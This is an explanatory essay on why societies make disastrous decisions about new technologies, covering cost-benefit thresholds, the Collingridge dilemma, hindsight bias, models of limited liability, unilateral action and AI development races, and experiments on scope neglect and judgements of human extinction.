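# Why societies make catastrophic decisions about new technologies

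## What counts as a failed decision about a new technology

Companies, governments and alliances of states sometimes make decisions about powerful technologies that end in disaster, even though most of the people involved wanted to avoid one. Manufacturers sold chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, for decades before chemists found that they destroy the ozone layer. NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 after engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, and the seven people aboard died. Economists, psychologists, political scientists, sociologists and historians have studied how these decisions happen, largely in separate literatures, and do not agree on an explanation.

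Some scholars have doubted that societies often make disastrous decisions. Joseph Tainter, who wrote the most cited book on the collapse of ancient societies, found it hard to believe that a complex society with administrators and labour at its command would do nothing while its resources ran down. Diamond (2003), in *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, replied that several had done so. He added that groups, unlike individuals, can also make bad decisions because their members have conflicting interests.

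An institutional failure is a decision, or a failure to decide, that was poor given what the people responsible could have known at the time, whatever the outcome. Ignorance of a danger is no excuse if the organisation never looked for it. The definition sets aside the outcome because bad decisions often end well. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson describes two cases, the early experiments in recombinant DNA and the building of new particle colliders, in which some experts feared that the research itself might set off a catastrophe. Other experts assessed the danger, the research went ahead, and nothing terrible happened. Parson accepts that this good outcome may have been the result of responsible management, or that the assessments may have been closer to ritual and humanity took a gamble and got lucky.

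### Two errors and the price of avoiding them

Someone deciding whether to restrict a technology can make two kinds of error. A false negative is failing to act on a real hazard, or acting too late. A false positive is restricting a technology over a hazard that turns out to be absent or very small. Reducing one error usually means accepting more of the other. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) borrows an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas: an emergency room accepts many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go so that it convicts few innocent ones.

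How much of each error to accept depends on what each one costs. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real and will do damage if nobody intervenes, *L* the loss it would then cause, and *C* the cost of protection. If the protection works, the possible costs are these:

| | Hazard real | Hazard absent |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | *C* | *C* (false positive) |
| Do nothing | *L* (false negative) | 0 |

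Protecting costs *C* in either column. Doing nothing costs *L* with probability *p*, so *pL* on average. Protection is therefore worth its cost when *pL* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/*L*. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit applied a version of this rule in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. The court weighed the burden of a precaution against the probability of an injury times its size.

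Take *L* = 1,000 and *C* = 1, in whatever unit. The threshold is then 0.1%, which is low, and it leads to records that look odd afterwards. Suppose regulators face a hundred new substances, each with a 1% chance of being harmful. Restricting them all costs 100. Leaving them all alone costs 1,000 on average. Restriction is clearly right, and yet about 99 of the 100 restrictions will turn out to be false positives, so a critic who counts them later will have an impressive list. Now suppose 2,000 other hazards, each with a probability of 0.05%. Protecting against all of them would cost 2,000 and save 1,000 on average, so the regulators should leave them alone. On average one of them will still strike, and the inquiry will find officials who had considered the danger and declined to act. Those officials decided well and had bad luck. (How often each error happens in practice is an empirical matter,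 which the arithmetic cannot settle.)

The threshold depends on the estimates used. If the protection removes only half of the risk, the threshold doubles to 0.2%. *C* has to include harm as well as money. Parson cites an estimate of 13,200 deaths from coal-fired electricity in the United States in 2010, about three times his total for the Chernobyl reactor accident, most of which is a projection of later cancer deaths. A ban on nuclear power that kept coal plants running would therefore have a large *C*. The threshold also depends on who bears the loss. Economists use "externality" for a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide. If a company would bear only a tenth of *L*, its own threshold is 1%. At probabilities between 0.1% and 1%, it can calculate correctly and still expose everyone else to a risk not worth taking.

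An irreversible loss lowers the threshold probability further, because *L* then includes everything that would have followed had the loss not happened. If that makes *L* 1,000,000, the threshold falls to one in a million. Averages are also less meaningful, because a firm that takes a thousand small gambles can offset its losses with its gains, while a society that loses a gamble on its own survival has no later gains. The simple rule also leaves out the value of waiting. A government can lift a needless restriction next year but cannot reverse an extinction, so it may be sensible to accept a burden somewhat greater than *pL* to keep the choice open while evidence comes in. But delay can cause irreversible loss too, as when patients die before a delayed drug reaches them. Setting *L* at infinity makes the rule unusable, because any probability above zero then justifies any precaution, however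 burdensome, even two that contradict each other.

Decisions are even harder to judge when the probabilities are unknown. Before the *Challenger* disaster, as Price recounts, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the agency's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. If the acceptable risk were 1 in 1,000, a launch would be well within the limit by the managers' figure but ten times too risky by the engineers'. Both groups could at least refer to the shuttle's flight record. For the collider fears, Parson notes, the probability may have been extremely low or may have been unknowable, and the choice between those descriptions depends largely on how one defines probability.

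Price responds that the bar for taking a danger seriously should fall as the possible loss rises, so that the burden of proof lies on whoever wants to dismiss it. This seems right when *C* is small, as it is for commissioning an investigation, but it helps much less in deciding whether to ban something valuable. The precautionary principle goes further by allowing restrictions when serious harm is possible but unproven, though regulators still have to work out how serious and how likely the harm must be.

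### Where in the process a decision fails

Diamond sorted disasters by the stage at which a group goes wrong. A society may fail to anticipate a problem, fail to perceive it once it arrives, perceive it but not try to solve it, or try and fail. These categories are useful even though he called the boundaries between them fuzzy and archaeologists have since disputed his account of Easter Island, his opening example.

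The use of chlorofluorocarbons was a failure of anticipation. People thought the gases were harmless until Molina and Rowland worked out in the 1970s how their chlorine destroys ozone high in the atmosphere. Diamond gives several reasons for failures of perception: the cause may be invisible, like missing nutrients under lush vegetation; large yearly swings may mask a slow trend, as they did with global warming; or the managers may live too far away to see the damage. His example of failure to act is the mining companies of Montana, which until 1971 dumped copper and arsenic waste into rivers because no law made them clean up. When the state passed such a law, companies found they could extract the ore and then declare bankruptcy. Individually, the many people who lost had little reason to fight the few whose profits were large, certain and immediate. His example of trying without success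 is leafy spurge, a weed with roots 20 feet deep that Montanans know well but cannot get rid of.

Some of these cases deserve more blame than others. Diamond says that the first colonists of Australia had no way to perceive that the soil was running out of nutrients, so by the definition above their ruined farms were a misfortune, not an institutional failure. The mining companies, by contrast, understood what they were doing. Diamond thought failure to act was perhaps the most common of the four, but this was an impression and he gave no count. His scheme also covers only false negatives, so it leaves out societies that perceive a problem that doesn't exist and succeed in acting on it.

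### Why new technologies give little chance to learn

It is especially hard to both anticipate harm and act on it in time when a technology is new. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that people can control a technology most easily before they know its effects, and that by the time they know them, control has become slow and expensive. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, note that later writers on responsible innovation widely cite this Collingridge dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his argument.

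Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, anyone could have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could foresee smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the harm, but by then too many other things depended on the car. Parson adds a political reason, which is that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, who organise to defend it, while the harms are delayed and spread thinly. An international report on AI, summarised by the law firm Wiggin, calls the same problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers can act early on thin evidence and perhaps hold back innovation, or wait for good evidence and intervene too late.

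Parson's review of forty years of regulation shows that control is sometimes possible, so the dilemma can't be literally true. When a new machine does harm in a familiar way, such as by burning fuel, regulators can predict the harm without understanding the machine. The risks of nuclear plants and airlines were harder to predict, but engineers could build in several layers of protection because these systems were few or standardised, competent organisations ran them, and almost nobody opposed strict safety measures. The dilemma is hardest to escape when a technology does harm in a new way, or when the harm depends on how millions of people choose to use it.

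Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people would discover a mistake quickly and could undo it cheaply. Croy objects that this still requires prediction. Flexibility costs money, and a developer who knows nothing about future harms cannot tell how much of it to pay for. In 1908, for example, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution. Croy concludes that ignorance comes in degrees (the effects of an electric car in 1990 were far more predictable than those of a petrol car in 1908) and that developers should keep at least some correctable options among those they pursue. I find no good reply to his objection for cases of complete ignorance, but such cases are rare.

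People can also correct only the errors they notice, and when disasters are rare, most errors go unnoticed. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, engineers need about 3,000 uses without a failure, because a system that failed exactly that often would still have a 5% chance of such a run. Airlines reach such numbers quickly and also record many minor faults, but a new kind of reactor or laboratory does not. A plant with a 1% chance of disaster every year has an 82% chance of running for twenty years without one. Parson likewise points out that few deaths over a few decades do not prove that anyone managed the risk well.

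### Judging decisions when the outcome is known

A disaster leaves plenty to study, but the people studying it already know the outcome. This can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been predictable once one knows it. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the three 1975 experiments that provide the classic evidence for this bias.

In the first, students in Israel read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some read only the description. Others also read a final sentence stating which outcome had occurred, and for most of them that sentence was false. Readers without an ending put the probability of a British victory at 34%, compared with 57% among those told that the British had won. A false report of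 a Gurkha victory raised the estimated probability of that outcome from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the events, and in every one, readers gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had occurred, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Readers told of a British victory gave more weight to the detail that British officers had learned caution after early defeats.

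That much could be reasonable, since an outcome is evidence about what was likely. The other two experiments are more troubling, because people could not set aside their knowledge of the outcome when asked to. Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still rated the reported outcomes 9.2 points too high. He asked another 94 to guess the answers of students who had not known it, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Members of an accident inquiry have to set aside the same kind of knowledge.

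Attempts to repeat the second experiment have given mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, tested 890 people and found a medium-sized effect (0.60 standard deviations). Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, a preprint, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians and a pooled effect of only 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists another failure, but it is probably the same study, because the wording closely matches the Brazilian abstract. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that the bias appears in a wide variety of experiments and real settings, and that warning people about it has no discernible effect. The bias is probably real, but its size in any given inquiry is unknown. The practical remedy is to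 rely on what people wrote down before the event.

The other problem, which documents do not solve, is that investigators study disasters but seldom study projects that went fine. Imagine 1,000 projects, ten of which end in disaster, and suppose that in eight of those ten a manager had overruled an engineer's warning. If managers overruled warnings in 400 of the 1,000 projects, the disaster rate was 2% with an overruled warning and 0.33% without, so overruling multiplied the risk by six, though 98% of the overruled projects still ended well. If managers overruled warnings in 800 of the 1,000, the rate was 1% either way and overruling made no difference. The ten accident reports would be identical in both cases, so investigators would need to study the projects that went fine to know which case they were in. This is why Diamond's successes, such as Tonga and eighteenth-century Japan, which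 saw the danger of deforestation and managed their forests, matter as much as his collapses.

Formal models can show that sensible choices may add up to disaster, and experiments can isolate the causes of a misjudgement. Researchers can use political data to test whether real governments behave as the theories predict. Accident investigations can trace where a warning stopped being passed on, and histories of single technologies can follow a decision over decades. Counts across many hazards can include cases that drew little attention. In AI development, observers can judge decisions before anyone knows how they will turn out.

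## Models of how reasonable actors reach a disastrous result

Economists and philosophers have built simple models in which every actor behaves sensibly and the result is still a disaster. The modeller specifies what the actors want, know and can do, then works out what they will choose. The models are useful for learning which assumptions are enough to produce the disaster, since those are the conditions to look for in real cases.

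### Owners who cannot pay for the harm

Suppose a company can start a project that will earn it $10 million but has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The company owns assets worth $500 million, and a disaster would bankrupt it. Its expected loss is 1% of $500 million, or $5 million, so the project leaves it $5 million better off on average. The expected harm to society is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, so even after counting the company's earnings, the project leaves society $90 million worse off on average. An owner who understands these figures and cares only about the company's money will go ahead.

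Most of the harm here is an externality, because it falls on other people. The owner's liability is also limited, because a court that ordered full compensation could collect only what the company has. This limit matters most for very large disasters. The company loses the same 500 whether the harm is 500, 10,000 or 10 million, so any harm beyond 500 does not affect its decision. It would turn this project down only if it stood to lose more than 1,000.

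Limited liability also weakens the owner's incentive to make the project safer. A safety system costing 3 that halves the risk would save society 50 on average but the owner only 2.5, so the owner won't buy it. Liability rules can narrow this gap, but a bankrupt company still can't pay.

The example's main weakness is that it leaves out benefits to other people. If the project also brought 150 to customers and imitators, society would gain 60 on average and the owner would be right to proceed, though for the wrong reasons. Such benefits can be large. Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, note that over 150 years average income in the United Kingdom rose more than sevenfold and life expectancy doubled from about 40 to 80. They credit technology with a large part of this, and the figures already include the harm from past accidents. A government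 that made inventors pay for all the harm they caused would stop some useful projects, because inventors keep only a fraction of the benefit. But Beckstead and Ord add that this record may not yet reflect the most important risks, those that could threaten humanity's survival.

Limited liability also explains little when the people deciding would die in the disaster themselves, or when they sincerely want to do good.

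### Well-meaning actors who can each act alone

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models actors who all want the common good and disagree only about whether a project would serve it. Any one of them can carry out the project without the others' consent.

Suppose a project has a true value of −1, meaning it does harm, but nobody knows this. Each actor estimates the value with a random error, which follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. A single actor gets this wrong only when the error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. With five independent actors, nobody goes ahead only if all five judge the project correctly. The chance of that is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so at least one actor goes ahead 58% of the time.

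When any one of several actors can go ahead alone, the one with the highest estimate of the benefits decides for everyone, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high even if none of the actors is biased. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done the same and had not. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

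An obvious remedy is to give everyone a veto, but this produces the opposite error. If a project is worth +1 and any of five actors can block it, at least one will wrongly do so 58% of the time. Under the same assumptions, four ways of deciding compare as follows:

| Who decides | Harmful project (−1) goes ahead | Useful project (+1) does not |
|---|---|---|
| One actor | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five can act | 58% | 0.01% |
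| Any one of five can veto | 0.01% | 58% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 3% |

UN Security Council vetoes, and treaties that take effect only when every signatory ratifies, can fail in this way. Majority voting works well here because one extreme estimate can't decide the outcome. Actors who cannot hold a vote can protect themselves by asking what the project is probably worth given that everyone else has considered it and declined. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, when true values also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, each of two actors should go ahead only if it estimates the project's value at 0.54 or more. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1.

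The 2011–12 dispute over H5N1 bird flu shows how hard it can be to know which of the two errors to fear. Two research groups, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and both wanted to publish. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked the journals to leave out the methods. In March 2012 it supported publishing revised versions, and both papers appeared later that year. According to Beckstead and Ord, supporters of such experiments expect them to help with vaccines and with spotting dangerous strains in nature. Critics reply that the work does little for vaccines, and that laboratories sequence natural samples too slowly for it to help much with surveillance.

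Informed people disagreed about whether publication would do more good than harm, and nobody could undo it afterwards. The decision would have fallen to the most optimistic researcher or editor if any one of them could have released the methods, or to the most worried board or government if each had held a veto. The journals waited for advice, so this is more a case of people trying to avoid the curse than of the curse itself. It also remains unclear whether publishing was a mistake.

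The model's main weakness is its assumption that errors are independent. Five experts who have all read the same misleading report will tend to be wrong together, and if their errors were identical, the risk would be 16%, the same as for one actor. The risk for real groups probably falls between 16% and 58%. People also notice when others hold back, and some will wonder why.

Historical support for the model is doubtful. Bostrom and colleagues concede that past unilateral action may have done more good than harm. Daniel Ellsberg, for instance, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have objected. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay posted on an online forum, builds on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies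 may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse moved them closer to the right amount of such action. That may be true, but it makes the curse very hard to detect in the historical record.

### Rivals who race

Most developers of a valuable technology are not indifferent to who finishes first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, although the mathematics fits other races with a large prize for the winner. Their variables are:

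- *n*, the number of teams.
- *c*, a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*. When *µ* is large, skill matters much more than risk-taking.
- *s*, the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e*, the enmity between teams. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. When *e* is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

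Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's technology works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

Two teams are in a race with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to just under 60% and its expected payoff to 0.54, even after allowing for the 10% risk of disaster. The other team can reason the same way, so complete safety cannot last.

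Teams stop cutting safety when a further cut would lose them as much as it gains. Reducing safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, because the technology works only with probability *s*, so the gain is *εse*/*µ*. The loss is *ε*/*n*, the extra risk of disaster multiplied by the chance that the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), but *s* cannot exceed 1.

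In the example, this gives *s* = 0.5, so the probability of disaster is 50%. Each team still wins half the time, but its expected payoff has dropped from 0.5 to 0.25. Both would have been better off staying safe, but a team that did so alone would have lost the race. The probability of disaster would be 80% with five teams, and zero with two teams and half the enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, the formulas give no risk when neither team knows either team's capability, a 33% risk when each knows only its own, and a 42% risk when both know both.

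Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose complete safety, the follower could cut its own safety to just under 0.7, win, and still have nearly a 70% chance of success. To remove that temptation, the leader lowers its own safety to 0.3. The follower could then win only by abandoning all precautions, which would make disaster certain, so it gives up. The leader wins the race and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. A narrow lead is therefore very dangerous if everyone knows about it. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

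This result can reverse within the same model, because full information can be safer than private information when enmity and *µ* are both low. It also depends on the highest score always winning. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck, so that a lead only raises a state's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on how "decisive" the race is. When a lead adds little to that chance, states have little reason to cut safety, and those that can see a wide gap compete less, so public information is safer than private information. In the case they plot, public information is more dangerous only when the race is decisive enough for a lead of 0.1 in score to give more than about a 65% chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that the race becomes more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can cause a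 disaster too. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, a lagging state holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams also choose only once, so none can respond when another slows down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep developing until they decide to stop for good. While the risk is low compared with the profits from further development, each firm wants to continue whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, they do stop at that stage, because the first to stop knows that its rival will see it and follow. If they learn of each other's decisions slowly enough, both may continue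 forever, which makes disaster certain. The same happens if each firm trusts too little that its rival is rational.

Information about whether a rival has stopped therefore tends to make this race safer, though not always. With faster detection, a firm also loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, and at middling levels of trust this can eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where firms can pause and resume, Fudenberg and Koh find that a delay before rivals can see each other's progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. They also find that a low risk of disaster leaves racing as the only equilibrium, a middling risk allows either racing or restraint, and a high risk rules racing out. Because the firms in this model care only about their own lost profits, a risk too small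 to slow them down could still be far too large for everyone else.

These results bear on the common argument that rivals should race because they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where going faster is each side's best choice whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this for AI, arguing that advocates of racing may overestimate the prize and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If each side would prefer to stop whenever the other did, both need good reason to expect that the other will stop. Giving them that reason is hard, but much easier than persuading someone to act against their own interest.

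Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of an externality. The model has three frontier AI developers, which are companies that build the most capable general AI systems. A catastrophe caused by any one would wipe out all three, but each counts only its own share of the danger it adds, which is the externality. With illustrative numbers, racing takes them from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. If development at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, removing the rivalry first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If it carries a 25% risk, removing the rivalry first closes 69% of the gap, and rivalry accounts for less if the externality is removed first.

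This result is partly built into Gan's method, however, because Gan assumed how fast the developers race and then made the rivalry strong enough to explain that speed. Rivalry therefore accounts for whatever the other motives do not. Another finding depends less on that step. If every developer published all its discoveries immediately, the race would slow to the coordinated pace, because nobody could get ahead. Real companies publish late and keep some research private.

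The race models' answers depend on features nobody has measured, such as how decisive a lead is and how quickly a rival would notice a pause. The models also assume that every team has the same, correct view of the danger. Real developers disagree about the risk, so a race may also suffer from the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic team sets the pace. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind in a laboratory version of an AI race were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

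### Governments that inherit a small yearly risk

Some dangers come from keeping an arrangement that is slightly risky every year, as many people think nuclear deterrence is. A 1% chance of disaster each year becomes a 63% chance over a century, though it sounds tolerable in any one year. This is because the chance of avoiding disaster for 100 years is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%. Even a yearly risk of 0.1% comes to almost 10% over a century.

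Each government may still gain by leaving the risk in place. Suppose the disaster would cost 1,000 and a government could remove the risk permanently for 60. During a four-year term the chance of disaster is 3.9%, an expected loss of 39. A government that counts only losses during its own term will therefore not spend the 60. If all 25 governments in a century make the same choice, together they accept an expected loss of 634 to avoid a single payment of 60.

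The problem is worse when the harm crosses borders. If the disaster would strike the whole world and this country would suffer a fifth of the damage, the government's expected loss over its term is only about 8. Beckstead and Ord call protection against such disasters a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whoever pays. Even a large country acting for its own citizens may therefore spend too little on it. They add that regulation has the imbalance Parson described, with concentrated costs and thinly spread benefits, and that many of the people who would benefit have not been born.

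The weakness of this arithmetic is that it treats the yearly risk as known and constant. If people learn from experience and the risk halves every twenty years, a risk that starts at 1% adds up to about 25% over the century and hardly grows after that. Uncertainty also lowers the total. If the true yearly risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero, the average is still 1%, but the chance of disaster over a century is 43%, because half the time there was never any danger.

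A long enough record of survival can narrow the range of plausible estimates of a risk. Beckstead and Ord point out that humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping them out each century, the chance of lasting this long would be less than 2%, so the natural risk per century is probably lower than 1 in 500. The records of new technologies are too short to support the same inference.

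Living with a risk is not always a mistake. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) compares the choice to deciding whether to play Russian roulette for a million dollars. Someone healthy and comfortable should refuse, but someone penniless with an illness they can't afford to treat might reasonably accept. Similarly, a society might reasonably accept a dangerous technology if life without it would be bad enough. The 25 governments above fail because a cheap remedy was available. If removing the risk had cost 2,000, they would have been right to leave it alone.

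### Whether the models describe real decisions

These models show that a disaster can happen even when none of the actors is stupid or malicious. Each administrator in a complex society may have good reasons to leave a problem to somebody else, so such a society can let a disaster happen, which Tainter doubted.

Modellers have done little to find out how often this happens. Emery-Xu and colleagues went further than most by matching their model to four historical cases, one for each combination of public or private information about rivals' capabilities and a large or small gap with the leader. Their case of private information and a large gap is the race for long-range missiles in the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States believed it was behind and built quickly.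 When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

The story fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because the model predicts how much safety a state will give up and the story only shows how many missiles a state built. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose the cases knowing how they had ended, and with one case per category, almost any pattern could be due to chance. A real test would use races chosen without regard to their outcomes and measure what each side spent on safety.

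## Experiments on how individuals judge rare and extreme risks

Psychologists have found that people often err in the same direction when they judge risks, whereas in most of the models above, actors either see the danger correctly or make errors that cancel out on average. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that biases already known from laboratory experiments would also distort judgement of global catastrophes. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall examples, and nobody can recall a human extinction, so he expected them to underestimate the risk. He also expected them to care too little about the scale of a catastrophe, because feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of deaths.

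A third prediction was that people would put too much trust in detailed stories. At a forecasting congress, one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events together can't be more likely than one alone. The same error can make people trust a reassurance too much when it depends on seven safeguards all working. If each works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all seven work together only 48% of the time, and people tend to guess higher.

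Yudkowsky acknowledged that no one had run experiments on how people judge human extinction, so he extrapolated from studies of birds, floods and dice. Psychologists have since done so, and their results support some parts of his argument better than others.

### Whether people pay more to prevent more harm

Scope neglect is the tendency for people's concern to barely grow when the number of victims grows greatly. In the best-known example, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked shoppers in Atlanta malls how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil (*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, 1992). One group read that 2,000 birds were dying, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The groups' average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively, and the median was $25 in all three.

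Exxon paid for the study after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. The company expected its opponents to use similar surveys to estimate the cost of the damage, so it stood to benefit from a result showing that such surveys were unreliable. The researchers said Exxon did not influence the design, and Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass the test.

Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, attributed the result more to the survey than to the shoppers. The questionnaire described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so a shopper who cared about the population more than about individual birds could sensibly have seen three small losses. When Carson reanalysed the data with the highest and lowest answers trimmed, payments rose with the number of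 birds, but his equation implies only about a third more money for a hundred times as many birds. He conceded that anyone who accepts a quick survey in a shopping mall should count this one as evidence of scope neglect.

Schkade and Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people and asked them to think aloud. The average payments were $84, $62 and $122, which did not follow the expected order. After Carson removed the two largest answers, the averages rose as expected, from $54 to $62 to $88. Because the order depends on two of the 87 people, the result is weak support for either side.

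Other surveys show payments rising, though by much less than the harm:

| What people would pay for | Increase in scope | Increase in payment |
|---|---|---|
| Saving birds from oil ponds | 100 times | 1.1 times |
| Reducing deaths from chlorinated drinking water | 600 times | 4 times |
| Protecting wilderness in the western United States | about 10 times | 2.8 times |
| Cleaning up lakes in Ontario | one district to the whole province | 1.5 times |

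Carson estimated the Ontario figure from a graph by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had described the difference as slight and reported no statistical test. Yudkowsky repeats Kahneman's description.

Whether these answers are mistaken depends on what they measure. Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch thought people were buying moral satisfaction, which costs about the same whatever the cause. Carson replied that motives do not matter if people would actually pay. He added that economic theory implies that people will pay more for a larger amount of something they value, but not how much more. For example, a household willing to spend $80 on 2,000 birds could hardly spend $8,000 on 200,000.

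Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, objected that the usual test only checks whether payments rise by a statistically significant amount. They found that in the vast majority of studies it was impossible to tell whether the rise was large enough. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, replied that the critics had misread their survey, which was one of those criticised. In a 2020 comment, the economist Whitehead questioned the data behind a later test by Desvousges's team, which replied with a list of twelve mistakes it said he had made.

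A household with a limited budget has a better excuse than a government for paying little more to prevent far more deaths. A safety agency that divides a fixed budget among hazards has to compare 2,000 deaths with 200,000. If it gives the larger hazard only a tenth more money because 200,000 deaths feel slightly worse, it will probably save far fewer lives than it could.

Experiments on charity have tested whether feelings for victims shrink as their number grows. In one experiment in *Compassion Fade*, the average donation fell by 37% as the number of unrelated children in need rose from one to eight, but it didn't fall when the eight children belonged to one family. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* repeated an earlier experiment, this time with more than 1,000 participants, and found slightly more compassion for many children than for one, the opposite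 of the original result. There is fairly good evidence that people respond too weakly to large numbers, but the stronger claim that they care less about many victims than about one is not reliable.

### How bad and how likely people think extinction is

Human extinction is the extreme case of a large-scale harm, because it would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations from existing. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested whether people take the loss of future generations into account, using about 2,500 members of the British and American public and Oxford students. In a first survey of 183 Americans, 78% said that human extinction would be bad.

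The main experiments used a question adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. Someone who counts only deaths should choose the first difference, while choosing the second fits the view that extinction is uniquely bad because the loss of humanity's future matters more.

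Only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the Americans chose the second difference, as did 37% of the students. Schubert and colleagues then changed the question for other participants:

| Version of the question | British who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
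| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long, very happy future | 77% | 67% |

The zebra and sterility versions were meant to weaken people's focus on human deaths, and the reminder was meant to draw attention to the future. All the changes had a statistically significant effect except sterility in the American sample. People seem to focus on the immediate victims and leave out the future unless reminded of it.

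But this is partly a moral disagreement. Someone who has thought carefully about future generations may still hold that people who will never exist lose nothing. Schubert and colleagues also asked people devoted to preventing extinction, and 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. Their view helps explain why they chose the cause, but it doesn't show that the other participants were mistaken. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that the others may have been mistaken but is far from proving it.

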